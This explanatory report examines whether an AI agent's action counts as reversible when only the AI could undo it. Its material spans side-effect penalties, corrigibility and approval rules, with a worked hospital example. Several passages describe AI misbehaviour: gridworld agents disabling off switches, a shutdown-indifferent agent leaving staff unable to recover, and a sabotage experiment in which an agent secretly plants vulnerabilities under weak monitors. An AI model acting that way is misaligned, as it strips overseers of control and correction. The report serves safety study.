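# Who can undo an AI's action, and whether an action only an AI could undo counts as reversible

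## What it means to say that an action can be undone, and by whom

An action is reversible if someone can restore what it changed to its earlier state, or close enough by some stated standard. This matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools, for instance by editing files, updating a database or booking a flight. Many designers and regulators of these agents would let them take reversible actions with little or no human review and reserve review for irreversible ones.

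That arrangement assumes that somebody suitable could undo the action. But an AI might reorganise records in a way that it could undo in an afternoon and the people who use them could not undo at all. Whether such an action should count as reversible is an open question, and few authors have addressed it in those terms. Most of the relevant arguments come from related work on the side effects of AI systems, whether such systems accept correction, recovery from agents' mistakes, bargaining, and the loss of skill.

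In this report, the acting AI is the system that took the action or proposes to take it, and the reversing party is whoever would undo the action. The reversing party might be the acting AI, the company that provides it, another AI, or people. An action is AI-only reversible if only the acting AI, or another AI about as capable, could undo it.

### Reversibility as a relation

Whether an action is reversible depends on who would reverse it, what means they have, how long they have, how much money and effort it would take, and how fully they must restore the earlier state. "Reversible" is like "affordable" in this respect, since a house is affordable for a particular buyer on particular terms, even though "reversible" sounds like a property of the action alone. Speakers usually leave most of these conditions unstated, but changing one can change whether the same action counts as reversible.

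The claim that closing a browser tab is reversible is neither true nor false until the means of reversing it are specified. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) show this in *Can You Undo It?*. They typed text into web forms, closed the tab without saving, and tried to recover the text. In Chromium and Firefox, the browser's command for reopening a closed tab restored the contents of a plain text box exactly, but in Safari the box came back empty. Text in a box with formatting controls was lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved every keystroke locally restored the full text in all three. The browser versions and test methods also differed, so these results can't be used to rank the browsers.

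The same dependence appears in formal definitions. In automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with computing sequences of actions that reach a goal, *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) calls an action reversible if there is a way to undo all its effects, and defines the general notion relative to a set of possible actions and a set of states. Different parties can take different actions, so under the same definition an action can be reversible for one party but not for another. (A later refinement, reachability, concerns how surely and quickly a given party can get from the present state to another.) An action may also have several possible results, and a plan that undoes one may not undo another. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore calls an action "strongly reversible"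 only if some plan can reverse it whichever result occurs.

Some definitions specify who must be able to undo the action. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) defines a side effect as irreversible when the runtime, the software that passes an agent's commands to the outside world, "cannot, alone, restore the prior state". On this definition, deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime does not control is irreversible, even if the store's administrator keeps nightly backups. Metere also counts a file write as reversible exactly when it passes through a buffer that can still discard the change, so the same write can be reversible or irreversible depending on its route.

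In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) treat reversibility as a feature of the agent's available actions and don't specify who does the reversing. They distinguish actions with an exact inverse, such as creating a file, from those that allow only compensation, such as booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee. They also argue that a cleverer planner cannot remove the cost of compensation, because no planner can unsend an email. This is right about delivered email, which no one can unsend, but it is less helpful when one party can reverse an action and another can't. The cost of undoing an action and the standard for counting it as undone can also vary by degree. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls in advance, gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and shows the cost of each action.

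Undoing an action can mean restoring things to how they were before it, or to how they would be now if it had never happened. These two states differ more the longer people keep working after the action. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer add to a different paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit. Putting back a saved copy of the whole file restored the original contents exactly, but erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A procedure that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the procedure stopped and left the file unchanged.

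### Authority, competence and information

To undo an action, a party needs authority, competence and information about the earlier state. Suppose a woman changes the settings on her father's home router to get a new television working, and the next day he wants the old settings back. He has the password and a slip of paper with the old values on it, but he lacks competence because he has never opened a settings page and does not know how to use one. A neighbour who maintains networks for a living could restore the settings from the same slip, but she lacks authority because nobody has given her the password or asked her to touch the router. The daughter has both the password and the skill, but if the slip has been thrown away and she does not remember the values, she lacks the information she needs.

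Authority covers both access and right, and a person can have one without the other. A former tenant who remembers the password can get in but has no right to, while an owner who has forgotten it is locked out. Anyone can press the reset button on the back of the router and get a working network, but it won't be the one the father had.

These gaps differ in when people can close them. The father can hand over a password after the action, but someone must record the earlier state before it disappears. People who lack the skill to undo the action can learn it or hire someone who has it afterwards, but they may not have enough time.

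Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration by an agent. A full record of the prior state must exist, the agent must already be able to restore that state without another person's intervention, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. These requirements cover information and authority but don't list competence separately, probably because putting back a saved file takes little skill. The third requirement limits people as well as AIs, since neither can undo a stranger's having read a confidential document.

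### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI restructures a hospital's drug-stock and scheduling records, and the old records survive in an archive. If the hospital wanted the old system back, that AI could restore it in 1 day. An independent AI, with a different developer, operator and access rights, could restore it in 10 days. The hospital's staff, working alone, would need 280 days. If the AI had destroyed the old records, nobody could restore them.

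If the staff have every password and the archive, their remaining difficulty is mostly competence. The archive shows how things stood on the day of the change, but the hospital has since taken deliveries and booked patients, and those entries exist only in the new form. Someone has to convert them to the old one, as with the second writer's paragraph but on a much larger scale. The acting AI devised the new arrangement and can reverse it. The independent AI has to work out the arrangement first, and so do the staff, who must do it by hand while running the hospital.

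How many parties can reverse the change depends on the deadline. All three can do it within a year. Only the two AIs can do it within a month, so at that deadline the restructuring is an AI-only reversible action. Only the acting AI can do it within five days. The hospital cannot freely choose the deadline. It has days if the new records misstate the stock of a drug that a ward uses every day, but it may well have a year if people merely find the new layout annoying.

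Suppose a manager must approve the change beforehand, on a form with a box marked "reversible". The acting AI could truthfully tick the box, but the manager will probably take the tick to mean "if this goes wrong, we can put it back", and the staff on their own would need most of a year to do that. Leaving the box empty would also mislead the manager, because it would put the restructuring in the same category as destroying the archive, and the manager has good reason to care about the difference.

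Designers of agent interfaces have faced a version of this problem. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns of a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility" and describes a rollback screen that shows beforehand which steps the system would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, want designers to describe an undo by its consequences rather than by the command's name. On the hospital's form, that would mean at least stating what will be restored and when.

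### Why approval rules use the label

The box matters because actions ticked as reversible are often exempt from review. Metere argues that operators who must approve every irreversible call end up rubber-stamping them all. Requiring approval only for actions that nobody can take back seems to save attention at little risk, since someone can correct the other errors later. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system that works this way. It runs actions that its developers have marked "never irreversible", such as scrolling, without asking. It asks the user about "always irreversible" ones, such as uploading a file, and sends doubtful cases to a second language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends approving low-risk, reversible, routine actions automatically and blocking irreversible ones until they are approved.

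Official guidance also leaves out who would undo the action. In Singapore, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the technology and media regulator IMDA, lists whether changes can be "easily reversed" among the factors that determine how much harm an error does, but doesn't say by whom. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions. One of its case studies concerns Dayos, an automation company that scored each type of internal IT request on severity, on whether human oversight was feasible, and on the question "Can the action be undone?" Low-severity requests that Dayos judged fully reversible, such as password resets, make up 60% of the total. The agent handles them with the requesting user's confirmation and no human engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. A human engineer could presumably reverse a password reset as easily as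 the agent could, so not specifying who can undo it does no harm there. It does matter for the hospital's records, because the acting AI would answer yes to the same question and the pharmacy would answer differently.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy based on five recovery classes. An agent may act first and notify people afterwards when it can restore the earlier state exactly by its own means, but it must ask every time when recovery requires a human. This is sensible for mistakes in a private file. But it also favours letting an agent proceed when it can undo the action without help, whether or not people could undo it themselves.

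The labels in current use seldom establish who can undo an action. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but as Waghmare and Sufi point out, these hints do not directly declare who has the authority to restore anything, at what cost or for how long. Their own register of 536 tools had a similar problem. When one of the two reviewed a sample, 75 of 148 ratings matched the register, and only one of the 31 tools that the register listed as exactly restorable kept that rating. The ratings differed partly because of different assumptions about who can perform the recovery. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the figures are weak evidence of which label was correct, but they suggest that labels leave much open to interpretation. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers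 and documents about agents and found a clear account of recovery in only 2. A single coder judged a hand-picked sample, and undisclosed recovery mechanisms may exist, but an outsider reading those documents could rarely tell who would carry out the recovery.

### Four answers and three disputed questions

Under what this report calls actor-relative reversibility, the hospital should mark the action "reversible" on its form, because the acting AI could restore the earlier state. Human reversibility requires that people could do so without the acting AI. The staff alone would need 280 days, so the action would not count as reversible in most emergencies. Supporters of indexed reversibility would replace the single word with a statement of who could reverse the action, by what means, within what time and at what cost. A fourth option is to measure human power instead of reversibility. In the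 formal work on the subject, human power is roughly the number of different goals people could still attain after the AI has acted.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the AI that made the change will be available, willing and able to undo it when the hospital wants its old system back. People also disagree about whether they have less oversight of an AI when only it can undo a change, and whether this gives the AI or its provider bargaining power over them. A third question is whether people will keep the ability to undo such changes over time, since the 280-day estimate assumes staff who still remember how the old system worked.

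## The view that an action is reversible if the AI that took it can undo it

On this view, the hospital's AI may tick the box marked "reversible" because it could restore the old records in a day. People often rely on the same idea in ordinary life. When an electrician takes a fuse box apart and tells the householder that she can put everything back, he doesn't ask whether he could do it himself, because she is there, she remembers where each wire went, and he would ring her if the lights went out.

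The acting AI often has the same advantages. It already has access to the systems it changed, it may have logged every step, and it can begin repairs at once, while anyone else would first have to find out what happened. It can also estimate before it acts whether it could undo the action, because any agent that plans has some model of what its actions do and can use that model to look for a way to reverse them. To estimate what a pharmacist could restore on a Sunday night, it would also need a model of pharmacists, which its designers would have to build and test.

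If an action fails this test, that is also strong evidence that nobody can undo it. When the AI is the most capable party involved and can't restore the records, the others probably can't either, though someone else may hold a backup or a password that the AI lacks. An AI that stops for review whenever it sees no way to undo an action itself will therefore catch most of the actions that nobody could undo.

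### Reachability

The formal version of the view comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A reward for crossing a room quickly gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a general penalty for side effects from the reward, so that nobody has to list everything the agent should avoid damaging. It uses a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, for example, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty.

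The penalty measures how far the current state has moved from a baseline state, and Krakovna and colleagues found the baseline difficult to choose. In one small simulated world, a diner waited for a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three measures they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. In another world, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, several penalties led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The researchers therefore favoured comparing the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only.

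Their measure of how easily an agent can get from one state to another is reachability:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$x$ is the present state and $y$ is the state to reach. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for every state, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is above 0 and at most 1, and any value below 1 makes slower returns count for less. At 0.99, reaching $y$ in one step scores 0.99, reaching it in a hundred steps scores about 0.37, and never reaching it scores 0. The number of steps can depend on chance, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over the possibilities, and $\max$ selects the policy with the highest average. If $\gamma_r$ is exactly 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and $R$ is the probability that the agent ever reaches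 $y$ under its best policy.

The simplest penalty is unreachability, $d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t)=1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ the baseline. The invented figures for the hospital, with a step of one day and a discount factor of 0.99, give the following penalties.

| Who restores the records | Time needed | Reachability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting AI | 1 day | 0.99 | 0.01 |
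| An independent AI | 10 days | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The staff alone | 280 days | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Anyone, if the archive is gone | never | 0 | 1 |

An agent trained with this penalty would use only the figure for the acting AI, because the maximum in the definition runs over that agent's own policies. The restructuring would therefore add almost nothing to its penalty. $R$ also accounts only for the time needed to reach a state. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent might be able to reach a state in one step but at a ruinous loss, and they suggest adding a term for such losses.

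Unreachability has another defect, unrelated to who does the restoring. It reaches its maximum of 1 for anything the agent can't undo, whether that is one broken vase or a hundred. In a third simulated world, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it down wedged it in a corner for good, while pushing it to the right left it movable. But even after pushing it to the right, the agent couldn't return exactly to the earlier state, because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore drew the same penalty, and the agent took the shorter route, which wedged the box.

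Relative reachability corrects this by asking how much the agent has lost across all the states it might want to reach:

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\max\big(0,\ R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\big)$$

The sum runs over all $n$ possible states of the world. For each state $s$, the formula subtracts how reachable $s$ is now from how reachable it would have been from the baseline. It counts losses, ignores gains, and averages over all states. Once the box is in a corner, no state with the box anywhere else can be reached, so with this formula the agent pushed it to the right instead.

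### Greater capability loosens the test

Both penalties depend on what the agent is able to do, and a more capable agent can do more. Krakovna and colleagues don't discuss the consequence, but for unreachability it follows in one line from their definition. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies available to an agent, and let $\Pi'$ be a larger set that contains all of $\Pi$. Then, for any two states,

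$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]\ \geq\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

because the best policy in the old set is still available in the new one. So $R$ cannot fall when the agent gains policies, and $1-R$ cannot rise. Whenever the agent learns a faster or surer way back, the penalty for the very same change shrinks. The result holds for a given change in a given world with the same baseline and discount factor. A more capable agent may also make changes that a weaker one couldn't, and some of those may be harder to undo.

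The gridworld experiments show this effect on a small scale. Each agent began with an estimate that no state could be reached from any other, and updated it as it found paths. The same push of a box could therefore count as less reversible early in training than later on.

Relative reachability behaves less simply, because it is a difference between two quantities that both rise with capability. An agent that can't fire pottery loses nothing, by its own measure, if it cracks a kiln. Once it has learned to fire pots, cracking the kiln puts finished pots out of its reach, and the penalty goes up. But there is a ceiling on how far it can go up. From the current state the agent can always restore the baseline first and carry on from there, which means that

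$$R(s_t;s)\ \geq\ R(s_t;s'_t)\,R(s'_t;s)$$

for every state $s$. Each loss in the average is therefore at most $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, and so is the average itself. In other words, relative reachability never exceeds unreachability, and the ceiling comes down as the agent gets better at restoring things. It reaches zero for a change that the agent can restore with certainty and with no delay, or with any delay at all if $\gamma_r$ is 1. For the hospital's records the relative penalty could be at most 0.01, however many of the staff's own options had gone.

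The penalty also compares a world where the agent is off with one where it is on and working only on the repair. Krakovna and colleagues construct the baseline with a "do nothing" action, which they define as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. They worry that if the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty would overlook coffee that the agent spills in a car that was going to crash anyway. Reachability, by contrast, assumes that the agent stays on and devotes every later step to getting back. If the hospital switched the AI off after the restructuring, the relevant reachability would be the staff's, which is 0.06 instead of 0.99.

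The off switch also caused trouble in the experiments. In one environment, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the never-acted baseline, agents trained on the loss-only form of relative reachability disabled the switch, while agents with the plain unreachability penalty or a penalty that counted changes in both directions left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for their preferred baseline here, and the environments are tiny, but the pattern has a clear explanation. An agent that has shut down can reach nothing, so staying on is a gain in what it can reach, and a loss-only penalty does not count gains.

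### Attainable utility preservation

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, made those gains count. His method, attainable utility preservation or AUP, gives the agent a handful of extra reward functions besides the one for its task. It doesn't pursue them. It works out how well it could do on each if it tried, and pays a penalty when an action changes that:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

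$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the largest total of the extra reward $R_i$, with later reward discounted, that the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The vertical bars mean that a gain in ability adds as much to the penalty as an equal loss. The agent divides this sum by a scaling term, multiplies it by a number $\lambda$ that the designer sets, and subtracts the result from its task reward.

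Turner's reason for looking at the agent's own abilities is probably the best defence of the actor-relative view in this literature. He describes a process in which designers repeatedly give the agent a reward function, see what goes wrong, and correct the function. The same agent must then pursue the corrected goal, and if it has already wrecked the factory's equipment, the correction is useless. Preserving the agent's abilities therefore preserves the value of correcting it, as long as people can still do so. This condition is why Turner also penalises gains in what the agent can attain. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown can attain more, but people can no longer correct it.

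Turner tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds, using extra reward functions generated at random. The agents had to avoid wedging a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then discarding it, and interfering with a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with a perfect model of the environment passed all five tests. A version that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test and passed the rest. A version without the model also disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead and underestimated the eventual gain. Krakovna's relative reachability failed the switch and vase tests, but Turner expects that it would pass all five with his baseline and his penalty on both gains and losses. The comparison therefore supports those design choices more than it supports AUP itself.

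AUP deals with an agent that gains power by taking an action, and it would catch some versions of the hospital case. If the new record system gave the AI quicker control over drug orders, what it could attain would go up and so would the penalty. But the formula has no term for what the staff can do. Take two states between which the agent can move quickly in either direction. Whatever it could attain from one, it could attain from the other slightly later, so every term in the sum is small. A restructuring that the AI can make and unmake in a day barely registers, even if it leaves the staff needing 280 days. AUP treats the agent's ability as a stand-in for people's, and the two come apart in just the cases at issue here. (Other researchers have built measures directly on what humans can attain.)

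*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), a recent descendant of AUP, drops the agent's abilities from the penalty. It keeps Turner's sum of absolute differences but applies it to scores from outside overseers, which could be smaller models, simple rules or anything else that returns a number. The more the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a designated safe action, the larger its penalty. The system also adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the user sets. Overman and Bayati prove this for any sequence of situations, provided that the safe action is harmless and that every other action gets some penalty.

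In the main test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model, each seeing the patch and four random files. With a target of 5%, the system let through sabotaged patches in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues. Always choosing the most minimal patch solved 12.0% with no sabotage, while always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but let sabotage through in 55.0% of cases.

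The match with the target is less impressive than it looks, because after each choice the system learned whether the patch was sabotaged, which the experimenters knew only because they had arranged the sabotage. The overseers' contribution was to the solve rate, which at this target was 2.3 percentage points higher than with always playing safe. Overman and Bayati also say that a method that controls a long-run rate does not suit very rare catastrophes. For the hospital, the change of evaluator matters more than the figures. An overseer could score how easily the staff could get their records back, and the acting AI could not raise that score just by becoming more skilled. But the method doesn't require any overseer to consider this, and if one does, the test is no longer actor-relative.

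### Recovery in current agents

Few current agents compute reachability over all possible states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact measure was impractical beyond gridworlds. Designers now look for a sequence of steps that would undo a specific action.

*POLAR* checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. For each tool that changes anything, a person writes down in advance what would undo the change and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, the system checks these notes against the current database and tries to assemble an inverse sequence. A step that another tool exactly reverses scores close to the maximum, a step that the agent can only compensate for scores lower, and a step with permanent or outside effects scores zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system refuses any call that scores below 0.80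 or has no complete inverse.

The experimenters ran six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. With the check, average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, while the two that had done best there without the check got worse. Five of the six got worse on the retail tasks, where the system often refused returns and exchanges. Customers may well have wanted many of those, and refusing them because they are hard to undo would make the system much less useful to a shop.

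It's also unclear how much the search for an inverse contributed. A stripped-down version recognised no inverse for any of the airline's tools, so it refused nearly every change. It raised task reward by 0.087 over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Task reward doesn't measure harm prevented. The system also never carried out the inverse sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

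*POLAR* shows one way to keep the test from loosening as models improve. It scores a call using the written notes and the state of the database, so replacing the agent with a cleverer model would not change the score for that call. The inverse is also a short list of tool calls, which a clerk with the same access could probably follow. However, someone must write accurate notes for every tool, and a missing warning about a permanent effect could let a bad call through.

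According to *POLAR*, STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, works in bounded batches of actions and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so far so that it can reverse them, starting with the latest. The system keeps or reverts each batch according to a measure of severity. One agent therefore changes the service and another restores it, but both belong to the same system, and an operator who lost that system would lose both. The record of actions is more useful than a mere claim that the AI can undo them, since someone else could in principle use it. But STRATUS deals with recovery only after acting, so nobody can inspect beforehand how the actions would be undone, a weakness that *POLAR* aims to fix.

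Published work on agents seldom includes mechanisms of either kind. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on the memory and other lasting state of AI agents. They found that 27 provide any form of rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption, or what resources it requires. The 27 cover three kinds of rollback: reverting a stored fact, backing out of a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The third kind matters most to the hospital, and Ding and colleagues think it is even rarer than rollback in general.

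These counts don't give the share of agents that can undo their actions, because the collection includes surveys, benchmarks and older work on human memory, and its compilers call it a scoped map, not a census. But they searched specifically for work on rollback, so too little searching probably doesn't explain the whole shortage. An agent that says it could undo something therefore often has no tested procedure for doing so.

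### Whether almost everything becomes reversible

The main objection to the actor-relative view is that it would count almost everything a very capable AI does as reversible. If the hospital replaced its AI with one that could restore the records in an hour, the penalty in the table would drop from 0.01 to about 0.0004, but the staff would still need 280 days. Where reversible actions are exempt from review, more actions would become exempt as the AI improved, and people would review fewer of the changes they could not undo themselves.

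Defenders of the view can answer that "almost everything" is too strong. No skill can recover a destroyed archive or take back a leaked secret, so the test would still count both as irreversible. For other actions, they can say the test should loosen. A broken leg is a less serious injury where there are surgeons, and nobody calls it permanent just because the patient can't set the bone himself. If an AI really can restore the records in an hour, a mistaken restructuring does less damage than it used to. Designers who distrust an AI's estimate of its own skill can count only recoveries that someone has written down or rehearsed, much as *POLAR* does.

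This reply refutes the idea that people's inability to undo something makes it irreversible in every sense that matters. But the patient can usually choose among surgeons, and the surgeon usually isn't the person who broke the leg. Reachability is a maximum over what the agent could do, and the formula doesn't include the chance that the agent will do it. The hospital therefore gets the result the score describes only if the AI is still running and carries out its best plan for restoring the records. The score is a fair estimate if the staff merely dislike the new layout, but it may be far too high if they want the old records back because the AI has started to go wrong.

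## The view that an action is reversible only if people can undo it without that AI

A hospital that no longer trusts its AI will not want to ask it to restore the records. Supporters of human reversibility would therefore ignore what the AI could restore and leave the box on the manager's form empty, because the staff would need 280 days to restore the records alone.

### The argument from oversight

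People oversee an AI so that they can correct its mistakes. Some of those mistakes come from a fault in the AI, and the sensible response may be to switch it off, so people must be able to correct mistakes while the AI is faulty or off. They couldn't then reverse an action that only the AI can undo, so an approval rule should not count that action as reversible.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because most mistakes are probably ordinary ones that the AI can fix, such as when it misread an instruction or the staff changed their minds. But the manager fills in the form before the action, when nobody knows which kind of mistake it will turn out to be.

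*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says an overseer must be able to revoke an agent's credentials and restore a safe state. Revoking the credentials can prevent the restoration, because an agent without them can't help with it. The paper also says that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible act offers "notification rather than control". Similarly, an overseer who can recover records only through the AI can only ask it to make a correction.

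The argument excludes only the acting AI, so it does not show that people must undo the action themselves. An independent AI might do it instead, a possibility that matters more for indexed reversibility. A supporter of the view could answer that the second AI also needs oversight, so the same argument applies to it.

### Wiener and Collingridge

Parts of this argument are much older than AI agents. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. He compared their overseers to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he has no sense of his body's position.

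Wiener also cited the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. The hospital's staff are in much the same position with their archive.

But Wiener was writing about stopping a machine in time, and he said little about undoing its effects. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Switching it off then would not get rid of the bottles. Wiener's remedy was to make quite sure of the machine's purpose beforehand, which requires much foresight.

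David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), thought that people seldom have such foresight. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies depend on it and changing it has become slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, people could easily have changed the motor car, but its effect on the air was impossible to predict.

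Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and undo its harm quickly and at little expense. The hospital's difficulty grows in the way he described, with every week that staff use the new records. He did not ask whether people might need the technology itself to correct the mistake. The question hardly arose, because a motor car can't help anyone undo the spread of motor cars.

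### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such an AI at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems.

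Soares and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable systems "may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation", but they do not conclude that people must be able to do without that cooperation. They hope for an AI that has no incentive to resist correction, and they think it unwise to build one that wants to resist but can't. They are mainly concerned with correcting the AI itself. Human reversibility goes further than corrigibility because it also covers the AI's effects on the world and requires that people can correct them without the AI's help.

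Their mathematics does give the view some support. In their model, an agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers may or may not press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. One function, $U_N$, scores its normal work and another, $U_S$, scores how well it shuts down. If the agent expects a lower score after a press, it has a reason to prevent the press, and if it expects a higher one, it has a reason to bring the press about. A method called utility indifference tries to remove both incentives by adding a correction $f$ to the shutdown score:

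$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1]$$

The correction makes the expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]$$

$U_S$ has dropped out, so when the agent chooses its first action, it gives no weight to how things would go after a shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machinery halts when someone presses the shutdown button.

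The same reasoning applies to people's ability to restore things, if the designers include that in $U_S$. Suppose the hospital's AI can restructure the records quickly, or do it carefully and keep copies the staff can use. The scores below are invented, and the chance that someone switches the AI off is 10%.

| Method | Score if the AI stays on | Score if someone switches it off | Average without the correction | Average with the correction |
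|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Careful | 99 | 90 | 98.1 | 99 |

Without the correction, the agent prefers the careful method, but it would score even higher if it could keep people away from the button. With the correction, it leaves the button alone and picks the quick method to gain one point. Soares and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this failure but leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs, and they found no design that met all their requirements. So even if an AI is willing to be switched off, the hospital can't assume it has left the staff able to cope afterwards.

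### Abortable plans

Soares and colleagues also ask what shutting down should mean for an AI that is partway through constructing a building. If the AI drops the controls of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has started, parts of the AI must stay on for hours or days.

Yudkowsky (2016), one of the co-authors, later described a way to reduce this conflict. *Abortable plans* gives the example of an AI that is told to paint a car pink and begins by making self-copying nanomachines to do the painting. Pressing a shutdown button suspends the AI but might not affect the nanomachines already at work. An AI with an abort button would have designed the nanomachines from the start so that an abort instruction at any moment makes all of them, including the copies, destroy themselves. The unfinished plan and the abort together would then have very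 little effect on the world.

Lawyers have also noticed that stopping an AI may not stop what it has set going. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) warns that with AI agents "a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere". He surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None of the seven fully specified what must be preserved or when operation may resume. His proposals include fallbacks that do not depend on AI, for use when the stop itself fails.

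Yudkowsky's abort falls slightly short of human reversibility because it still needs "a minimum of further action on the AI's part", which might be no more than passing on a signal. A broken AI might not pass on the signal, and one that has been switched off can't. A stricter version would let people send the signal themselves, over a channel that the AI doesn't run. People would also have to test the self-destruct mechanism beforehand, since the AI designed it and may have designed it badly. They would still be relying on the AI's design, but they could inspect it while they could still refuse the plan. They would also need some assurance that the AI could not later disable the mechanism or build machines without it.

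Aborting a plan also does less than fully restoring what it changed. Yudkowsky describes interrupting a plan under way, and destroying the nanomachines would not by itself take the pink paint off the car.

A stricter plan for the hospital would keep the old system running alongside the new one for a while. The AI would write a program that converts new deliveries and bookings back into the old form, and the staff would test it on a copy of the records with the AI disconnected. If the test took four days, the staff would need about four days to undo the change without the AI, instead of 280.

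Waghmare and Sufi include a similar precaution in their scheme for classifying agents' actions. For a change to count as restorable from a saved copy, an operator must declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and must confirm the copy before the agent acts. Their experiments also show why a rehearsal is worthwhile. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the documented way of undoing a saved change failed to restore everything when a merge was still pending.

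### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

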